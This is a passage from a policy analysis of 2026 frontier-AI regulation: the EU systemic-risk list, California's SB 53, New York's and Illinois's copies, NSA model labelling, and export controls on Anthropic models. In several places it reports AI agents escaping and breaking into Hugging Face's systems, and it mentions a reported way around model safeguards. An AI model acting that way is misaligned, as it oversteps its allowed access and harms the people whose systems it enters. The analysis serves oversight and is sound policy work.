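Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The article gives no date for the first version. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have published a list or to have designated any model below the compute threshold. Its announcement of August's enforcement powers and its November notices about the panel and the workshop mention neither.

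The AI Office must have a working list, since it knew which companies to ask about Article 55. Everyone else has to guess which models are on it from rough compute estimates like Epoch AI's. A company that wants to modify a model can't look up which of the two fallback limits applies. The public also can't see how many developers have argued against the label or how many have succeeded, so it can't judge how often models that don't belong in the class exceed the threshold.

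### What the label has changed so far

The label's clearest effect is to let the Commission demand answers about safety. The Commission can request documents from any developer of a general-purpose model, but only developers of labelled models have duties on systemic risk, incidents and security. Without the label, it would have had much less basis for asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents escaped. California also had a label, but its incident rules didn't cover the Hugging Face attack.

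The label didn't prevent that attack, although the duties it carries had been in force for almost a year. This is weak evidence against the label, because the Commission couldn't fine anyone until the following month, and the models may have been exempt as research or as versions of older ones. Incidents after August 2026 will be a fairer test.

It is also too early to tell whether the questions have made any model safer. The companies' answers aren't public, and both had other reasons to improve their security, including bad publicity and, in OpenAI's case, a lawsuit from California. The Commission has not announced any fines or restrictions on models under these rules. A published evaluation of one labelled model, with the changes its developer made afterwards, would be better evidence of the label's value than another round of questions.

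## How California, New York and Illinois make developers classify themselves

California's SB 53 defines a class of developers, and any company that fits the definition has the duties the law assigns to that class, even if no official has identified it. The company doesn't have to notify the state that it qualifies, whereas a company that crosses the EU's compute threshold has two weeks to notify the European Commission. New York and Illinois have copied California's method, but so far only California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a track record.

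### How a developer recognises itself

A company works out its status from the computing power it plans to use in training and its revenue. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, it becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. It is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

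Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for its main training run and another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. California adds the two together, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. If the company planned both stages from the start, it is in the class as soon as training begins. If it decides on the second stage later, it probably joins the class at that point. If its revenue was $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027, the heavier duties begin in January 2028.

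The rule is less clear for a company that adapts someone else's model. California counts the compute used in the original training run as well as in later changes, so a small firm that downloads a very large model and fine-tunes it slightly might have "trained" a frontier model. The EU at least has a rough guide for such cases, which is whether the changes used more than a third of the original compute.

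Self-classification lets duties begin without an agency first building expertise or opening a case, and no official can use the label to punish a company they dislike. But it also leaves no decision to appeal. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU procedure for arguing that a model above the threshold isn't among the most capable, so a large but mediocre model stays in the class. A developer that thinks the law doesn't cover it can ignore the duties, and a court would decide whether it was right if the attorney general sued.

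People also calculate their own income tax, but tax authorities can check their returns against reports from employers and banks. California has no independent record of training compute. The vetoed SB 1047 might have created one, since it would also have put duties on companies that operate computing clusters, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS.

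Outsiders disagree about which developers are in the class. CSIS used Epoch AI's data from May 2026 to count three models above 10^26: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It concluded that in practice the law would cover only those two companies. Epoch AI's earlier list also put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above the threshold, but that estimate was speculative.

California's Department of Technology must consider this problem when it reviews the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the act requires it to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that an earlier draft would have let the attorney general revise the definitions directly. Legislators removed that power.

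### What a large developer must do

For example, a company with $2 billion in annual revenue that is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the precautions it takes based on its assessments, its use of outside testers, and its protection of unreleased models from theft.

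Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't prescribe any thresholds or precautions. A company that promises to withhold any model that helps novices make nerve agents until two outside laboratories have approved its safeguards would break that promise if it released such a model with only one laboratory's approval. It is hard to see how a company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" could ever break its promise. A cautious company's lawyers therefore have a reason to make its framework vaguer.

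The company can also change its promises. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company would have to explain a change like Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 level if the change was material, but nobody would have to approve it.

The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only the basic facts.

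A company does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Instead, it must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public may learn least about models that a company considers too dangerous to release.

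The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But few events count as critical safety incidents. If foreign spies copied the parameters of the company's most dangerous model, SB 53 wouldn't require a report of the theft unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe.

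Employees could still warn the authorities, but the act's special protections cover only those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who maintained the company's computers and came across the same danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

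Employees who do qualify have fairly strong protections. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give monthly updates to the employee who made the report and inform directors every quarter.

Only the attorney general can seek fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. For the invented company, that is 0.05 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum would be 3 percent, or $60 million. The fines also apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't. The attorney general would have to use another law, such as the one against unfair competition.

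### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined large developers by their compute and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment replaced the compute definition with California's revenue test and cut the fines by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July.

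| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days in the bill that CSIS compared |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes, with stronger duties on internal reporting |
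| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's shorter deadline could lead developers to report incidents to California sooner too. If a developer discovered an incident on 1 March that met both states' definitions, its report would be due in New York by 4 March and in California by 16 March. After reporting to New York, the developer would have little reason to wait another twelve days to tell California.

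New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act and enforce parts of it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office can write rules. This might let it respond without waiting for the legislature if a new kind of incident exposed a gap. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services much less freedom, allowing it to make regulations only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards in place of the state's.

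The annual audit in Illinois is the largest departure from California's approach. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as a compliance audit that an independent third party must carry out. The auditor could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But a company whose framework sets weak thresholds could easily pass by following it. A developer that wrongly decides it is outside the class won't hire an auditor, so the audit can't reveal that mistake.

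### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 missed other incidents in its first year besides the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and none of these triggered the state's disclosure rules either, as Constantin reported. The public learned of all these events because the companies chose to disclose them.

OpenAI's proposed remedy would extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring that anyone was hurt. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

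Nobody outside the state government can tell how many incidents developers have reported under the law, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services will start producing annual summaries only in 2027. These will be anonymous and combine all incidents, so they may not reveal which company had a problem or how serious it was. A low total could mean that models are safe, that the definition is narrow or that companies are failing to report.

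Attorney General Rob Bonta complained in November that OpenAI had not provided detailed information about dozens of other incidents, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). He also accused the company of misleading the public. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the state's lawsuit reportedly relies on older, broader laws, so SB 53 has not yet had a real test in court.

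The published documents are more informative. In its system cards, for example, Anthropic explains which tests it ran on its models and why it judged them to be below CB-2. However, little of this is due to SB 53. The legislature acknowledged in the act that major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law adds penalties for developers that stop publishing, mislead readers or break their promises.

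The frameworks are also hard to compare. The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the law's duties let each company use its own scale. Before the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, according to CSIS. A similar count of the 2026 documents would help measure what changed.

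The law's supporters accept that much remains unsettled. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. More than a year after the law passed, they still see open questions about which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to get enough information about serious incidents and to improve how models are evaluated.

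### Whether disclosure is enough

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check their claims. However, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

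The act largely supports the critics. It gives no agency the power to test a model, inspect a company's computers or reject a framework as too weak. A company decides whether it belongs in the class, what level of capability is dangerous, and whether its model has reached that level. The state can punish a company for lying, but only if it discovers the lie. Bommasani and colleagues noted that an earlier New York rule, which let companies decide whether it applied to them, had a poor record.

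The ban on misleading statements might even lead companies to say less. In the comments on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a walk-through of the act on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that silence is safer than a statement a court might later find false. The article's author replied that companies can't stay silent, because they must publish their frameworks and risk assessments. Both points seem right, since the act requires some disclosure in official documents, but an executive giving an interview can still avoid the subject.

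Defenders of SB 53 argue that a stricter law would not have passed. Besides requiring developers to be able to shut a model down, SB 1047 included annual audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Newsom vetoed it. Legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. CSIS found the same pattern across the states, where bills that mirrored what the industry already did became law and the most burdensome proposals failed.

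Another argument for disclosure is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for this reason. Even if a legislature had written the correct safety test into law in 2025, the test would probably have been out of date by the end of 2026, whereas a duty to explain the tests a company uses still applies when those tests change.

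Events since then partly support the defenders. California passed a narrow law, New York and Illinois copied it, and Illinois added the audits that California had dropped. Starting with a modest duty may have made it easier to add a stricter one later. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market. OpenAI has endorsed their shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

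The claim that the law produces information is weaker so far. The law has produced documents about planned releases, which companies mostly published anyway, but none about the accidents that officials most needed to understand. The political argument has also become less persuasive in California. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state government recommended official safety standards, mandatory independent testing at every stage of a model's life, wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Some of these recommendations go further than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

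California has two new laws on auditing, but neither requires a developer to have an audit, so a careless developer can still avoid one. Senate Bill 813 creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and the state must publish the criteria for approving them by 1 May 2027. An audit can count as evidence if someone later sues the developer, but it doesn't settle the case (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Starting in 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. These laws could supply the auditors that a mandatory system would need.

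### Federal challenges to the state laws

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also created a task force to bring lawsuits and raised the possibility of withholding federal money from states. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law that would override existing and future state AI rules.

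An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law with a statute, which is called preemption, or a court would have to strike it down. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In August 2026, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described preemption as a possibility, and Moses wrote in November that the federal task force was targeting California's laws. As of early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have changed any of the three laws. New York's own legislature made the large changes to that state's act.

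California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's if the federal one is roughly as strict or stricter. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate state law. The option could spare companies from filing the same report twice, but only if the federal government creates a standard that California considers strict enough.

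## How the US government labelled and restricted models in 2026

State laws leave each developer to work out whether it is regulated. Under the federal system created in June 2026, an intelligence agency decides which models get the label, using a test the public can't see. The label imposes no duties. But ten days after creating it, the government used a different power to restrict two of Anthropic's models, which gave developers good reason to doubt that cooperation is optional.

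### How the label came about

The policy changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, models like Mythos can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, faster than defenders can repair them. Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos and gave a preview to about 150 organisations working on cyber defence.

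In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The department already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the Congressional Research Service notes that these didn't provide for public reporting of the tests.

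The same month, President Trump rejected a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, and Trump told reporters that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days. His adviser David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called this a "game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

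### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials such as the National Cyber Director. Under the text in the Federal Register, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and officials can also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, to help protect critical infrastructure.

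The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before a public launch. If a developer planned to give its model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have it from 30 January, two months before the public.

The order treats covered models as useful for defence as well as dangerous. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate. Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The government therefore wants both to keep labelled models from attackers and to use them itself.

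The Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model". The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't get the label unless it was also good at hacking. Biden's order had named both cyber and biological dangers, along with escape from human control. The new order doesn't explain how a developer could have a label removed, or what happens to the label when better models make the labelled one unremarkable.

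Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or other approval before release. Developers can therefore refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the system could miss important models if major developers refused. The system could also miss dangers if the criteria were too narrow or the review too short.

### The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

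On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic announced that it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

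The government was worried because researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that could give users access to hacking abilities Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. If so, withdrawing two models would have done little to stop attackers, who could have switched to a competitor's model. The government didn't publish its assessment, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

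Lutnick partly relaxed the restriction on 26 June with a second letter, which allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable 5, the model for the general public, remained unavailable. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, after nearly three weeks.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic accepted continuing obligations that no AI statute had created. These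 obligations are too general for another developer to learn from them how to avoid similar restrictions.

None of this depended on the new label. Officials had until 1 August to finish the NSA's test, and the Commerce Department relied on export law instead of the executive order.

### Whether export law allowed it

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports by sending what officials call an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department often sends these letters about semiconductor exports, for example when a maker of chip equipment plans to sell to a suspicious customer in China. A broader public rule often follows.

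Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic cited two powers. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the public record gives some factual support for that fear, because of the models' reported hacking abilities, but it found three legal steps the department had not taken before.

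The department treated the model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce, instead covered a model's weights (its trained parameters). Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but the letter didn't identify any such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

It also treated remote access as an export. When a programmer in Toronto sends a question to a model on a computer in Virginia, the model's parameters never leave Virginia. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code moves. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have it.

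The last step was to apply the restriction worldwide. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person, including a Canadian lawyer or a German student. The government could argue that a spy can easily pose as a customer from a friendly country, but that would support strict identity checks more clearly than a licence requirement for every foreign person.

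Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. The controls ended soon afterwards, which may have left the court with nothing to block, but a future letter could raise the same questions. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could take the less drastic step of publishing a temporary export category with technical criteria, so that every developer would know which abilities worried the government.

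### A decision by one department

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the restriction before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. He told legislators that other agencies had not reviewed the restriction and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

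The difference matters because the letter had a much larger effect than most licence decisions. Three other departments can examine an application to sell one machine to a foreign laboratory, yet a single department's letter took two leading AI models away from users around the world. Other departments might have asked about the effects on allies, or on defenders who were using the models to find flaws. The need for speed may justify acting before a review, since attackers could have used the models in the meantime, but it doesn't explain why a review couldn't have followed in the next two weeks, while the restriction was in force.

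Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked Kessler about a Wall Street Journal report that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns about the models with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm or deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He pointed to an evaluation of the risks and said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, does that kind of work. CAISI's findings could have settled much of the dispute over how serious the weaknesses were. But officials had told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

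Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before funding more enforcement. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", and argued that this restriction did not meet those standards.

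### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. The company had planned to release it to everyone, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. OpenAI expected the arrangement to be temporary while the government developed a repeatable procedure.

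On 8 July, the government approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public got the model the next day, 13 days after the limited launch.

The government had given Anthropic an order, but it only made a request of OpenAI. One likely reason is that GPT-5.6 wasn't yet public, so OpenAI could limit access without taking anything away from existing users. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, suspects that OpenAI also had Anthropic's experience in mind when it agreed. This is plausible, although OpenAI might have agreed anyway. It had its own reasons to avoid a release that led to a large cyberattack, and it sells to the government, so a good relationship is valuable.

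Google also cooperated, giving the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The three leading American developers had all been through some version of the voluntary process by the time officials finished designing it.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework for voluntary cooperation by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials were supposed to specify how the government would protect companies' secrets during the 30 days of access, and which partners could use a model early. More than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent staff to a meeting about the document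 on 4 August. Forlini reports that some attendees suggested a further event, so it was unclear whether the text was final.

The White House chose not to publish the framework, though the executive order classifies the cyber test but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that the details being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. This left allied governments unsure whether they could count as trusted partners, and companies outside the meetings unsure what the process involved.

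Some details of the framework leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese outlet Yicai, adds that presidential advisers told companies at the meeting that the government wouldn't test open-weight models for now.

The exemption is hard to reconcile with the case for reviewing models before release, which is strongest for open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are released. A letter like the one to Anthropic would have achieved little if people had already downloaded Fable 5. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reply that open models increase competition and help defenders, and that early restrictions would strengthen a few closed developers. These are reasons to allow most open releases, but not to skip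 testing the models first.

The exemption may also apply only to the voluntary process. The executive order lets the NSA designate any AI model that passes the threshold, with no exception for open-weight ones. An open-weight model could therefore receive the label even though its developer had no established way to offer the government early access.

Pressure to publish the framework grew during the autumn. Five Democratic senators had written to the White House before the August meeting to ask for its criteria and for the basis of the export restriction. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication in September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't released it. It was still unpublished on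 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

According to 高, the White House also had not put any one official in charge. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary led the work together, so a developer with a complaint might not know which of them could resolve it.

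### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, though Trump presented it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers for AI. (He signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use it too.)

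The agreement asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
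- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The federal agreement covers more than the NSA's test, because companies must also watch for biological and chemical risks. It also addresses misconduct by the models themselves, which had become hard to ignore after the summer's break-ins. The agreement's third layer resembles the audit that Illinois will require from 2028, but Illinois can fine a company that refuses, while the agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

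Two of the signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start. Sacks, who advises Trump and didn't sign it, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The agreement allows for the commitments to be turned into law later. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, and that federal investigators would catch people who misused them.

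*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation that leaves some questions unanswered. One is surely how the public will know whether companies comply. An auditor who finds a serious failure reports it to the company's board, so customers and government officials may never hear of it unless the company publishes the finding.

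The Joint Commitment also does not settle when the government may restrict a model, so Anthropic could follow all four layers and still receive another letter from the Commerce Department.

### The Pentagon's different label

In February 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over the company's contract to provide AI services on classified systems. The two sides have been fighting in federal court. The designation concerns Anthropic as a supplier to the armed forces, although the name sounds like a warning about dangerous AI. A company's reliability as a military supplier does not show how dangerous its models are.

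| | Covered frontier model | Export-control letter | Supply chain risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | A model | Foreign access to named models | A company |
| Official concern | Advanced cyber capabilities | Diversion to foreign military intelligence | Reliance on the supplier |
| Who decides | NSA director | Commerce Department | Department of War |
| Immediate effect | None on the developer's right to release | A licence requirement, which led to a global withdrawal in June | Threatens the company's military business |

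The two disputes are legally separate, but they involve the same company and the same administration. Just Security noted that the earlier designation led some people to suspect that the government was targeting Anthropic in June. No other developer is known to have received such a letter, and Anthropic maintained that its competitors' models had the same weaknesses. But the government soon asked OpenAI for a limited launch too, and it lifted Anthropic's restrictions within three weeks, when it could have kept them much longer if it meant to punish the company.

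### Whether developers can refuse

Christopher Koopman, who heads the technology policy group Abundance Institute, objected to the executive order the day it came out. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post that Breaking Defense quoted. A developer's consent matters only at the next step, when it chooses whether to hand over access.

Koopman is right about models that the public can already use, because the NSA can test those without the developer's help. An unreleased model that exists only on the developer's computers would be much harder to test, so a developer that declines the programme can probably postpone the label until launch day. That helps the company but undermines the purpose of the order, which is to give officials and defenders time before a dangerous model becomes widely available.

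In the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. Kessler came close to saying that a developer that declines the voluntary programme should expect an export restriction. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the result was a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

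Critics on the right and left go further and call it a licensing system. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation was early to do so. Its blog post *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the executive order had created involuntary approval in practice. It complained more sharply that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", adding that even the administration didn't seem to know which precautions would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

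The August framework may have settled this question for participating companies, but outsiders can't check. Lutnick's terms for Anthropic also leave it mostly unsettled, because a developer could hire more security staff and still not know whether it was "proactively" addressing risks.

The word "licensing" describes some of what happened better than the rest. Under a true licensing law, a company can't release its product until an official agrees. On paper, American developers can still release models without asking, though nobody appears to have tested what the government would do if a leading developer ignored the programme. A licensing law would also normally require published criteria, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Developers under the present arrangement have fewer of these protections when the government intervenes.

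Developers have little protection against the label as well. The executive order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Courts also usually review a government decision only if it has some legal effect, and this label officially has none. A developer that lost customers because of a designation it thought was wrong might therefore struggle to get a court to hear its case. It would have a better chance of challenging an export restriction, as Legion tried to do, but only after the restriction had begun to harm its business.

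### Who checks the NSA's test

The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. In the group's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that no expert outside the process can catch errors.

Suppose the test has 100 hacking tasks and the NSA sets the threshold at 60. A model scores 63, but five of the tasks have a fault that lets any model pass without doing the work. The model's true score would be 58, below the threshold. A developer that saw the tasks might notice the fault, as researchers often do with public tests. But under the order, the NSA shares its assessments only "as appropriate", so the developer might never learn the model's score. The opposite mistake could be worse, since a model that scored below the threshold because of a badly designed task might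 reach the public without defenders getting early access.

Liu proposes that the government have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, assess models independently. These centres have secure facilities and experience of classified work, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would let someone examine the test without publishing it, but it would take some extra time and money.

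But these centres aren't fully independent of the government. They work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important customer that its test was poor. They would be better at finding technical mistakes than at resisting political pressure. A developer would also want some right to see the assessors' conclusions about its own model.

Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners. At present, an electricity company can't find out how to qualify. If a new model found a serious flaw in equipment that several electricity companies use, those with early access could repair it before the model's launch, while the others might learn of it only when attackers had the model too.

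### What needs to stay secret

The government has serious reasons to fear that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse the models' cyber capabilities. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison exaggerates what a single model can do, at least on the public evidence, but a tool that finds flaws in widely used software could help someone attack hospitals, banks and power stations at the same time.

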